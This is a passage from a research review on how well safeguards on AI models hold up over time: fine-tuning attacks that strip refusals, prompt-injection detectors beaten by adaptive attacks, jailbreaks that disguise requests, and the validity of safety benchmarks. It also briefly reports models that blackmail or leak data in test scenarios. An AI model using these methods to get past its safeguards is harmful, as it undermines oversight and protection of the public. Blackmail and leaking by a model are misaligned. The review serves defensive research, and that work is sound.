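Developers can't fix this just by checking for the faults that broke earlier defences. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a useless gradient, and warned that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers nonetheless began to treat defences without these signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences have useless gradients without showing the signs.

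### Which defences get re-tested

The record may exaggerate how often defences fail. Researchers may pick defences they expect to break, and they seldom publish an attack that didn't work. Suppose they break half of the defences they re-test, and publish 90% of their successes but only 10% of their failures. Of every 100 re-tests, they would publish 45 successes and 5 failures, so 90% of the published re-tests would report a broken defence.

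The number of re-tests is also small compared with the number of defences. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of papers and found 1,652 that appeared to propose defences for image classifiers. They count just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. Researchers usually don't regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at once by exploiting shared flaws. As a result, many isolated breaks go unpublished, along with the failed attacks. Some defences aren't re-tested because researchers can't run their code. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 defence papers with public code, and could get the code from only 46 of them to run.

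The two image studies limited this bias in how they chose defences. Athalye and colleagues attacked every defence from one conference that met their criteria, leaving out two with proofs and one that only claimed to resist attackers without full access. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that had appeared at one of three leading conferences and that each illustrated a distinct idea, and they reported the result for every one. Nasr and colleagues chose theirs to cover a range of techniques, which leaves more room for bias.

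Failures were less severe in a broader sample of defences. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 defences with one standard set of attacks. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported, but the gap exceeded 10 percentage points in only 13 of 49 cases, and 30 points in 8. Croce and Hein didn't adapt their attacks to any defence, so the true gaps may be larger.

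Automation could reduce the selection problem because a program can attack every defence and record each failure. In March 2025, the best AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tested succeeded 21% of the time against real defence code. AI agents have become much more capable since then.

### The defences that held

Both of the defences that held in 2018 used adversarial training. Seven years later, Nasr and colleagues still described it as the only approach of its kind shown to give meaningful robustness, if the developer searches for the most damaging attacks throughout training. Even then, it protects only against the kind of attack used in training. Three of the 12 language-model defences also used training on example attacks, and all three failed. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to training on fixed or weak attacks.

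The type of defence therefore predicted survival better than the reported score did, though two survivors are very few to generalise from. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that added adversarial training to another method were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Resemblance to the image defences that survived may not predict which fine-tuning defences will hold. Like those defences, TAR trains against attacks that it keeps simulating as the model changes, which would have supported an optimistic forecast. It resisted many short attacks, but some repeated runs of those attacks broke it. The better results so far come from VAA, which stayed robust on one of the four models that Zloczower and colleagues tested, and from data filtering, which outlasted other methods but didn't withstand every attack.

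Across the three re-test studies, 2 of 34 defences (6%) held, counting the partial failure as a failure. If these defences were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share that hold would be about 1% to 20%. The sample isn't random, and the studies measured failure differently, so the interval is only a rough starting point. It still suggests that a new defence tested only by its developers will probably fail under expert attack.

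### What a run of failed attacks can prove

A developer may have a defence that has survived every attack so far and want to know the chance that the next one will succeed. Suppose each attack independently succeeds with probability p. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, we set that chance to 5%:

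(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

Not all 28 test attacks in the early version of the TAR paper failed. If they had, the upper limit on the success rate of a further attack would have been about 3/28, or 11%. To lower the limit to 1%, a developer would need 300 attacks, all of them unsuccessful.

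The calculation assumes that the next attack comes from the same population as the earlier ones, and that the earlier ones were independent. The attacks tested on TAR weren't independent, because most were variations on one approach. In the published version, Tamirisa and colleagues used only four choices of training text for their 26 attacks on the biology safeguard. If attacks with the same text always succeeded or failed together, the 26 attacks would provide only as much information as four. Four failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 53%, while 26 independent failures would lower that limit to about 11%. The correct upper limit would lie between the two, depending on how similar the attacks' outcomes are. It would apply only to fine-tuning attacks, because all 26 were of that kind.

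### Estimating the chance of a new kind of finding

The rule of three only applies when nothing has succeeded. Once some attacks have worked, testers may want to know how likely they are to discover another kind of weakness. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for such problems in 1953, building on wartime work with Alan Turing. If testers have made n observations, and f₁ is the number of kinds that they have seen exactly once, then

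P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ f₁/n

The reason is that an observation would be new to someone who had seen the rest of the record exactly when it is the only one of its kind. This is true of f₁ of the n observations, so f₁/n estimates how often a new observation will be of an unseen kind.

Nasr and colleagues' competition produced 265 successful attacks on a defence called Spotlighting. If someone sorted them by technique and found ten techniques that appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next successful attack would use a new technique would be 10/265, or about 4%. This estimate depends on how finely they sort the attacks, because narrower categories produce more techniques that appear only once.

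Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist, brought this method to software testing in 2018. Testers often use fuzzing, in which a program feeds many generated inputs to the software and checks for errors. Even if a fuzzing campaign finds no errors, there is still a residual risk, the chance that the next input would reveal one. Applying the Good-Turing formula directly to errors would give an estimate of zero, because f₁ is zero when no errors have been found. Böhme instead counts something more common, such as the parts of the code that each input reaches. The chance that the next input discovers something new is then an upper limit on the residual risk, as long as triggering a new error also counts as a discovery.

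### Why an adaptive attacker breaks both estimates

Athalye and colleagues count an attack as adaptive only if someone builds it after the developer has completely specified the defence. If the developer then changes the defence, an attack built for the old version no longer counts as adaptive.

The rule of three and the Good-Turing formula both apply when testers draw attacks at random, so they describe an average over the attacks that testers are likely to draw. An adaptive attacker looks for the attack with the highest success rate. For example, if one of 1,000 possible attacks always works and the rest never do, a tester who sees 300 random attacks fail would correctly conclude that a random attack has at most a 1% chance of success. But an attacker who studies the defence and recognises its weak point can choose the working attack on the first try.

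An attacker who can choose among attacks can succeed far more often than the average attack does, even when the list of attacks is fixed. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to models that accept both text and images. Its eleven attacks disguise harmful requests, for example as code or as text inside a picture. With the best filter on one of the models, the attacks succeeded about 17% of the time on average, but at least one of the eleven worked for 66% of the harmful requests. The paper also reports that an attacker who received feedback succeeded 5.4 times as often as one who used the same method without it.

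Detailed knowledge of the defence also helps the attacker. Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 76% of their attacks on MELON, a defence against prompt injection, when they first attacked it without using any knowledge of how it worked, and in 95% when they used full knowledge of its design.

Software testers face a mild version of this problem. Many fuzzing programs keep the inputs that reach new code and generate later inputs from them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises as testing continues. Böhme and colleagues showed in 2021 that estimates designed for unguided fuzzing greatly understate the risk in this case. An engineer who relied on them might stop after a small fraction of the testing needed. Böhme and colleagues could build better estimates because they knew how the fuzzing program chose its inputs, but nobody knows as much about how future attackers will choose their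 attacks.

### Fixing the defence before the attacks exist

Researchers can measure a forecast's accuracy by splitting the evidence by date. They freeze the defence on a set date, record its score, and later test it only against attacks that appeared after that date. Developers can't tune the defence to attacks that don't exist yet, but they may already know the published method behind an ordinary held-out attack.

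Zhang and colleagues ran a small version of this test in 2026. Their defence converts disguised requests into plain text before a filter reads them. Six weeks after settling the wording of the conversion instructions, they added four attacks to the test. The defence produced a statistically significant improvement in eight of ten combinations of filter and model, the same number as for two image attacks used during development. The result is encouraging, but the attacks were new only to this test, since other researchers had already published them. The overall system also remained weak with the conversion step added, as at least one of the eleven attacks still worked on 68% or more of the harmful requests.

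Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, split a larger dataset by date. They collected 3,900 prompt attacks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and left it unchanged. The share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. With false alarms held at 0.1%, retraining the detector weekly on its own judgements cut the share of missed attacks from 4% to 0.3%. The unchanged detector is the closer comparison for an open-weight model, because the developer can't update downloaded copies.

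The decline was modest because Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or didn't try to get around it. They also sampled part of their data from a prompt-sharing website according to popularity, so the dates partly reflect when an attack became popular. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to four detectors of prompt injections, more than 90% of the attacks got past each of three detectors and 71% got past the fourth. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that splitting the data by date, without including adaptive attackers, measures ordinary change in attacks and can greatly underestimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

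In a stronger test for fine-tuning, developers would publish the weights of a defended model with a forecast of how much harm it would do after attacks of a stated size. Outside teams would then study the defence, attack it, and report every attempt, including the failures, much as cryptographers invite attacks on new ciphers. The organisers would need to decide in advance which attacks count, or they could choose the ones that favour their own view. They would also need to run the test from several starting dates, because attacks from the same period tend to share ideas.

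Open-weight models let researchers test whether robustness scores predict safety against later attacks without waiting for new ones, because a model file from 2024 is the same today. Researchers could score a varied group of these models using only attacks known in 2024, then attack them with methods that first appeared in 2025 and 2026. The correlation between the old scores and the worst new results would directly measure predictive validity, and the gaps between them would show how much to adjust a new score before relying on it.

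## When policies, access or abilities change

A robustness score can go out of date even if nobody invents a new attack. Developers test a model at a certain level of ability, against a certain list of forbidden uses, and with assumptions about who can access its weights. Any of these can change while the weights stay the same. Repeating the old test wouldn't reveal the change, because the attack would affect the weights in the same way, but the result could now lead to much more harm.

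### Resistance to one harm, compliance with another

A developer who protects a model against questions about biological weapons may decide a year later that the model shouldn't help with fraud either. The original safeguard may do nothing about fraud, and building it may even have made the model more likely to help with it.

The TAR biology models had this problem. Qi and colleagues tested them, without attacking them first, on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests on many subjects. The ordinary Llama model gave harmful answers to 22.2% of the requests, the first TAR model to 58.3% and the corrected one to 32.2%. On a second benchmark, HEx-PHI, the rates were 4.3%, 29.9% and 18.8%. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR's training made the models partly forget their earlier refusal training. Some of the harmful answers were probably poor, since TAR had also damaged the models' general ability.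 Still, a developer who looked only at biology scores would have missed the increase.

The corrected model also blocked more biology than intended. Qi and colleagues asked 100 harmless biology questions and measured the perplexity of the answers, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. Garbled text has a high perplexity. The average was 3.8 for the ordinary model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one. The corrected model would be a poor starting point if the developer later wanted to permit more biology questions.

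Whether resistance extends from one harm to another probably depends on the kind of safeguard. Refusals on different subjects seem to share some internal machinery, since one attack that Dombrowski and colleagues used removes a single "refusal direction" from a model's weights and makes it more compliant with dangerous requests in general. A defence that protected this machinery might help against many harms. Unlearning and data filtering, however, work subject by subject, so removing virology from a model's training text does little to stop it from helping with a cyberattack.

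### Four criteria for an immunized model

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) list four criteria a defence should meet before anyone calls a model "immunized": resistance, stability, generalisation and trainability.

To define resistance, the developer chooses a measure of harm, f, and its highest acceptable value, φ. A model has strong resistance if f stays at or below φ however long the attacker trains, and weak resistance if pushing f above φ takes more training than the attacker can carry out. If a new policy changes f or φ, a model that counted as resistant can fail the new definition even if its weights haven't changed.

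Stability means the defended model is about as good at harmless tasks as the original. Rosati and colleagues add that the defence shouldn't make the model less safe in other ways, such as against prompt attacks. The TAR models meet neither requirement.

A defence generalises if it still works when the attacker uses data the developer didn't have. That data may contain new examples of the same harm (in-domain generalisation) or examples of a different harm (cross-domain generalisation). Rosati and colleagues propose testing cross-domain generalisation by building the defence without one category of harm, such as animal abuse, and then attacking with data from that category. They say it is an open question how much cross-domain generalisation is realistic to expect.

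Trainability means that people can still fine-tune a defended model for harmless purposes. It should learn a harmless task in about as many steps as the original model.

Defences have struggled to generalise even within the same domain. Tong Li, Chenru Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, mostly tested defences for image models, including some meant to stop a picture generator from learning a particular artist's style. They measured protection as the percentage by which a defence reduced the resemblance between the fine-tuned model's pictures and the artist's work. One defence, IMMA, averaged 20.0% protection across five artists when the attacker followed the original test, 13.3% when the attacker used different pictures in the same style, and 9.1% when the attacker only reworded the captions. The figures for another defence,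 CLAMP, were 29.5%, 21.3% and 23.6%, in the same order.

The team then rebuilt the IMMA defence with five caption wordings instead of one. A reworded caption still cut the average protection from 18.8 to 8.8. These experiments concern painting styles, so the numbers may not carry over to dangerous requests in language models. But the protection weakened even though the forbidden use stayed the same, and adding a new forbidden use would be a much larger change.

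### Correcting a model that resists retraining

The fourth criterion, trainability, conflicts with the first. A developer correcting a model uses the same update rule as an attacker, but with different examples, so a defence that makes the weights hard to retrain can hinder both.

Rosati and colleagues found this conflict in a small demonstration. They trained a Llama 2 model towards refusals and away from harmful answers. The model resisted 75 steps of harmful fine-tuning and kept its general language ability, but it could no longer learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured records. They present this as an illustration of how to apply the criteria and don't recommend the defence.

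BECON, a newer method, has a milder version of the problem. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests whether protected language models can still learn three harmless tasks, and reports a clear trade-off between resistance to harmful fine-tuning and overall performance. BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

A defence against fine-tuning is likely to cause more difficulty when a developer loosens a policy than when it tightens one. To forbid a new subject, the developer has to teach the model more refusals, which a defence aimed narrowly at other harmful material may allow. But permitting a previously forbidden subject requires teaching the model exactly what the defence was built to keep out. For example, if a government decided that vaccine laboratories should have a model that can discuss restricted virology, a stronger defence would make the protected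 model harder to adapt for them.

The original developer can avoid working against the defence by keeping an unprotected copy of the model, correcting that copy, and applying the defence again. The new version would need its own robustness tests, because the old score was measured on different weights. People who build on the released model don't have the unprotected copy, so a hospital that wants to correct outdated medical advice, or a company that has to follow a new national rule, would have to work against the defence.

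Rosati and colleagues treat trainability, meaning that a defended model can still be fine-tuned for harmless tasks, as optional because a model can resist attack without it. But they warn that people with harmless purposes would then have a strong reason to undo the defence. Demand for models without safeguards was already visible in February 2024, when their search for "uncensored" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face returned 267 results. Such models can be used for fiction and role-play as well as for illegal content. Once somebody publishes a version without the defence, a malicious user can download it instead of attacking the defended model.

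They also mention cryptographic methods that would, in principle, let only an authorised person change the weights, so the owner could still make corrections. But anyone who runs the model on their own computer needs the weights there in a usable form, so the protection would have to withstand someone who controls the whole machine.

### Rules that a separate classifier reads

A developer can also keep the rules outside the model. A safety classifier is a second program that decides whether to block each request or answer. Most classifiers learn a fixed set of rules in training, but some also read a written policy every time they run. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a piece of text from the operator and judges whether the text breaks the policy.

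With such a classifier, an operator who wants to forbid help with fraud can add a paragraph to the policy without retraining anything. The operator can test the change the same day by running labelled examples through the classifier with the old and new wording. The classifier may still misapply a rule unlike those it saw in training, and attackers can write prompts to get past it, as Nasr and colleagues did with four prompt-injection detectors.

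A policy-reading classifier suits a company that runs a closed model, or one that hosts an open-weight model for customers and wants to follow the rules. Like other filters, it can't constrain someone who has downloaded the weights, because they can leave it switched off even if the developer publishes it with the model. Tests of the combined system therefore predict safety only where whoever runs the model has a reason to keep the classifier on.

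### When more people can reach the weights

Access to a model can widen through a release, a leak or a new fine-tuning service. Each gives attackers options that earlier tests may not have covered, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

Suppose a closed model has a classifier that stops 95% of harmful requests, and the model refuses 90% of the rest, so only 0.5% get an answer. If thieves copy the weights without the classifier, the rate rises to 10%. A short fine-tuning attack on the refusals could then raise it to nearly 100%. The original 0.5% was correct for the service, but it would have been almost useless for predicting the harm after a theft.

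A fine-tuning service gives outsiders less freedom than access to the weights does. The company still runs the training, so it can screen the customer's examples, limit the settings and test the new model before handing it over. If the screening works, a robustness test with full access to the weights will usually overstate what a customer can do. But screening doesn't always work. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-4, two teams found the model's safeguards easy to remove, according to the review of earlier attacks by Rosati and colleagues. Prompt tests run on GPT-4 before the service existed would not have measured this weakness.

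Access to Kimi K3.1 Pro changed within two weeks. Moonshot offered the model through its own apps and programming interface from October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. Until then, it could monitor use, block accounts and add filters. Afterwards, anyone could run a copy without these controls. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence expressly allows people to modify and fine-tune the model.

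A model's size still limits who can tamper with it. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, and its files are about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. No ordinary home computer can run that. But hardware gets cheaper, people can rent it, and one well-equipped group can share an altered model with others. A developer who relies on size as a safeguard therefore has to forecast the price of computing as well as the strength of attacks.

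### What the law asks of a test

Legal duties can change too, and an old test result may not meet the new ones. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to make their safeguards robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take into account how they will release the model. When they measure dangerous abilities, they should also try to match what realistic malicious users could get out of the model, using techniques such as fine-tuning.

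The code sets no attack budget and no passing score. How robust a model needs to be depends on the attackers its developer can realistically expect, so a test result that is sufficient one year could be inadequate a few years later, when more people can carry out stronger attacks. Signatories also have to revise their risk assessments when later developments undermine the evaluations behind them. A revised assessment can lead to stricter controls on the service for a closed model, but for an open-weight model it can only affect later releases.

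New rules may also cover a harm that earlier tests left out. In October 2026, China proposed draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering software vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The draft was still open to public comment. If regulators applied such rules to downloadable models, a developer with excellent results on biology would have to start over with hacking tests.

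### The same broken safeguard in a larger model

When a model's refusals fail, the damage depends on what the model can do. Dombrowski and colleagues measured this across five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Most of the models initially complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biological weapons, but removing their safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95%.

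Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on WMDP-Bio, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance rate to estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities". At 4% compliance, the smallest and largest models would score 0.02 and 0.03, but at 95% compliance they would score 0.52 and 0.81. The models would therefore look almost equally safe if they were tested only with their safeguards intact.

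The product probably understates the effect of size, because a model that guesses every answer and complies with every request would still score 0.25. After subtracting that 25% and rescaling, the smallest model scores about 40% and the largest about 80%, so the largest looks twice as dangerous as the smallest once refusals are gone.

Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but larger models lost less. Removing the refusal direction, which requires no training, left quality almost unchanged. The gap between intact and attacked versions also grew with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family. All of these models had ordinary refusal training, so the results don't show whether special defences would become stronger or weaker with size.

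A small model's robustness score may therefore correctly predict how often a larger successor will refuse after an attack but still badly underestimate the harm. To forecast harm, a developer also has to estimate what the successor will know.

### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would get past the refusals and asked how capable the model would then be (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The imagined attacker has strong technical skills, can gather specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

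The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. In one version of the attack, they rewarded compliance, and refusals fell to nearly 0% without loss of general ability. In another, they also trained the model to do as well as possible in biology using a web browser. In a separate version, they trained it on cybersecurity exercises.

The altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one biology test and lower on three others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high capability. On four external tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered model matched o3 on average and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and worse than o3 at cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues concluded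 that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biology abilities already available in open-weight models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

This kind of test doesn't require a forecast of how long a safeguard will last, which is a great advantage given how poor those forecasts have been. But it does require a forecast of how much more ability later attackers could get from the same weights. OpenAI used the best training methods it had in 2025, and better methods, browsing tools or software for running the model could later increase what attackers can get from it. The team tested one way of using more computing on each question, taking the model's most common answer over several attempts, and ruled it out because it brought no improvement.

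The comparison with other open-weight models goes out of date sooner than the comparison with a fixed threshold, because it depended on which models people could download in August 2025. Much stronger ones have appeared since. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the competing models and so probably underestimated what attackers could already do without gpt-oss.

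As a safeguard, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when training gpt-oss, but not when training its closed model o4-mini. The two models scored about the same on general tests, and also on biology tests once OpenAI had removed their refusals. Halving a dataset may leave most of its facts in place, because the same fact often appears in many documents. The result is evidence against light filtering, but it doesn't contradict the stronger effect that *Deep Ignorance* found with a much more thorough filter.

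### Knowledge from outside the model

Thorough filtering also has a weakness that grows as tools improve. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted long fine-tuning attacks but could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool. The fine-tuning test measures how hard it is to put knowledge into the weights, but a model that can read the relevant documents while it answers doesn't need the knowledge there.

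Circuit breaking, the defence that disrupts a model's representations of a subject, complemented filtering because the two fail to different attacks. But an attacker with the weights can use both attacks, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

How much this matters depends on the model's tools and on what the attacker can find. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse in its worst-case test because earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improved results on biology tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several books. Filtering still helps when the attacker doesn't know which documents to look for or when the facts aren't public. But a search tool that finds the right documents by itself would remove part of that protection without changing the filtered model's fine-tuning score.

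### Hacking ability and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Models' hacking abilities have recently changed faster than their other abilities. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began to solve some of its tasks in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 did so later that year. Anyone who removed a model's safeguards in 2025 and then ran this test would have found no danger, no matter how good or bad the safeguards were.

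Closed models have since become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with strong defences and tested whether OpenAI's models, with safeguards disabled, could break into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A success typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error made the models' starting position easier than intended, so the result doesn't mean that they could break into any well-protected company. But if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they could reach this level by mid-2027.

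Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities by removing cyberattack material from its training text and reinforcement-learning exercises, while keeping general programming. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these cuts. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%.

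The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Despite this new safeguard, the released model was far more capable at hacking than K3, keeping about five-sixths of the gain that the unrestricted version had made. A forecast based on K3's score would have been wrong by nearly 50 percentage points within one generation.

Another test supports this. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench in results published by IT之家, while the leading closed models in that table scored between 83% and 100%. An earlier evaluation published by NIST, the US government's standards agency, gave K3 32%. The two evaluations may have used different set-ups, but the gap between the K3 and K3.1 Pro scores is large.

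Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard the release is defensible, since the best closed models were stronger and, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same in-house tasks. But the standard only limits harm relative to other models, so downloadable models will keep getting better at hacking if every developer stays just behind the leader.

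The 81% score was also measured on the model as Moonshot released it. An attacker can fine-tune that model on the kind of material Moonshot removed. The version without cuts scored 90.5%, which gives a rough idea of how much ability might return. An attacker with less data and computing power might not reach that score, while one who trained for a narrower purpose might do better at that purpose. Recovery may be easier than with filtered biology, because hacking draws heavily on programming skills that Moonshot chose to keep. Fine-tuning the released weights and recording how the score rises with the attacker's effort could settle this. If a low-effort attack brought the score back to about 90%, the cuts would provide very little protection against anyone willing to retrain the model.

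## What validity studies of AI safety benchmarks have found

After attacking a model, testers usually measure the damage with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. StrongREJECT and WMDP-Bio are two examples. Any fault in the benchmark carries over to a forecast based on the score. Several studies from 2026 examined what safety benchmarks measure, and one compared test results with how models behaved after release.

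### Three checks on a test

A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing. A new mathematics exam, for example, should rank students in much the same order as an established one. A test has discriminant validity if its results don't depend on things it isn't supposed to measure. If every problem on the exam is set in a long story, the marks may depend on reading speed. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out both checks in 1959. Predictive validity, or agreement with later outcomes, matters most for a forecast and is the hardest to check.

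A test can agree with other tests (convergent validity) without predicting later outcomes (predictive validity), because tests with the same flaw will give similar results. Most of the evidence about fine-tuning robustness concerns convergent validity. Even Che and colleagues, who measured how well some attacks predict others, compared laboratory results with other laboratory results.

### Three rankings of the same 18 models

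In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) checked the convergent and discriminant validity of benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and decides which ones are unsafe. InjecAgent measures how well an agent resists prompt injections, or hidden instructions. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Eighteen models have results on all three, and their rankings differ widely:

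| Model | R-Judge (share of safe records judged safe) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18th | 17th | 1st |
| o3-mini | 1st | joint 6th | 4th |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6th | 1st | 13th |
| Mistral Nemo | 5th | 16th | 15th |

The three benchmarks cover different behaviours, so their disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. But a company that chose a model by its "safety score" would choose a different one depending on the benchmark. Llama's first place on AgentHarm may be misleading, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. On R-Judge, Llama did hardly better than guessing.

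Wang and colleagues first compared seven models and found that those with better R-Judge results tended to do worse on AgentHarm (a rank correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many comparisons of fine-tuning defences include seven models or fewer.

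The strongest correlation was between scores on AgentHarm and on a set of StrongREJECT requests disguised with three known prompt attacks. Across 19 models, it was 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. This is reasonable evidence that the two tests measure something in common, but both measure compliance with harmful requests, so it doesn't show that either measures safety more broadly.

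### General knowledge and the answer "unsafe"

For the discriminant check, Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge scores with two measures of general knowledge, MMLU and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). The correlations depended on how they scored R-Judge. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA. The share of safe records that a model judged safe correlated at only 0.16 with MMLU and 0.07 with GPQA.

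Recognising danger takes some knowledge, so a safety benchmark can reasonably correlate with knowledge, but the correlation makes progress hard to interpret. If a developer's new model has a higher balanced accuracy than the old one, the safety training may have improved, or the model may just know more. More knowledgeable models also don't reliably behave more safely. Among the original 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour). The correlation weakened to −0.16 when the team expanded the group to 40 models.

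R-Judge's main score has a more basic problem. It uses F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. The model o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. If 90% of the records were unsafe, the program that always answers "unsafe" would have an F1 of 0.947. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5 in both cases, the same as guessing.

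Fine-tuning tests that measure only harm have the same weakness, which is why TamperBench and TamperTest also measure general ability.

### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined whether scores on the benchmark HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, measure one underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of its datasets seemed to test refusal. On three of them, the models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, with usable results for 81 models on 398 items.

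Their first test was a convergent check on the items within the benchmark. If all the items measure the same tendency, one number per model should be enough to predict which items it passes. In a standard version of this idea, the probability that model i passes item j is

P = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's tendency to refuse, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply the item separates models, and σ converts any number into a probability. The alternative gives each model three numbers: one for direct harmful requests, one for requests set in a longer scenario, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

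The team hid a fifth of the results, fitted each version to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. They measured error by log-loss, which is lower when the predicted probability of the actual result is higher. The best version with one number per model had a log-loss of 0.322, and the version with three had 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the actual result rose from roughly 72% to 77%. The version with three numbers predicted better in all five repetitions.

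A single score therefore doesn't adequately summarise all three types of request, but much of the problem comes from the copyright items. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests. Scores on direct requests and scenario requests correlated at 0.785 with each other, but at only 0.451 and 0.603 with copyright scores. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, the benefit of separating the other two types shrank to 0.015, so a single score summarises those two fairly well.

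The second test was a discriminant check. If HarmBench measures only refusal, models with the same overall tendency to refuse should score about the same on each item, whichever company built them. The team compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in this way and found that 13 of the 398 items still favoured one company. When they matched the models separately on each of the three types of request, only one item did. Most of the 13 differences may therefore come from combining unlike requests into one score. But the finer matching relied on the same items it was testing, so it could also have hidden real differences between the companies. Stewart and colleagues used HELM's scoring of HarmBench, and the original scoring might give different results.

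A tamper resistance score can also combine different things, such as lost refusals and missing knowledge, so two models with the same average score could need very different attacks to become dangerous.

### From a score to expected harm

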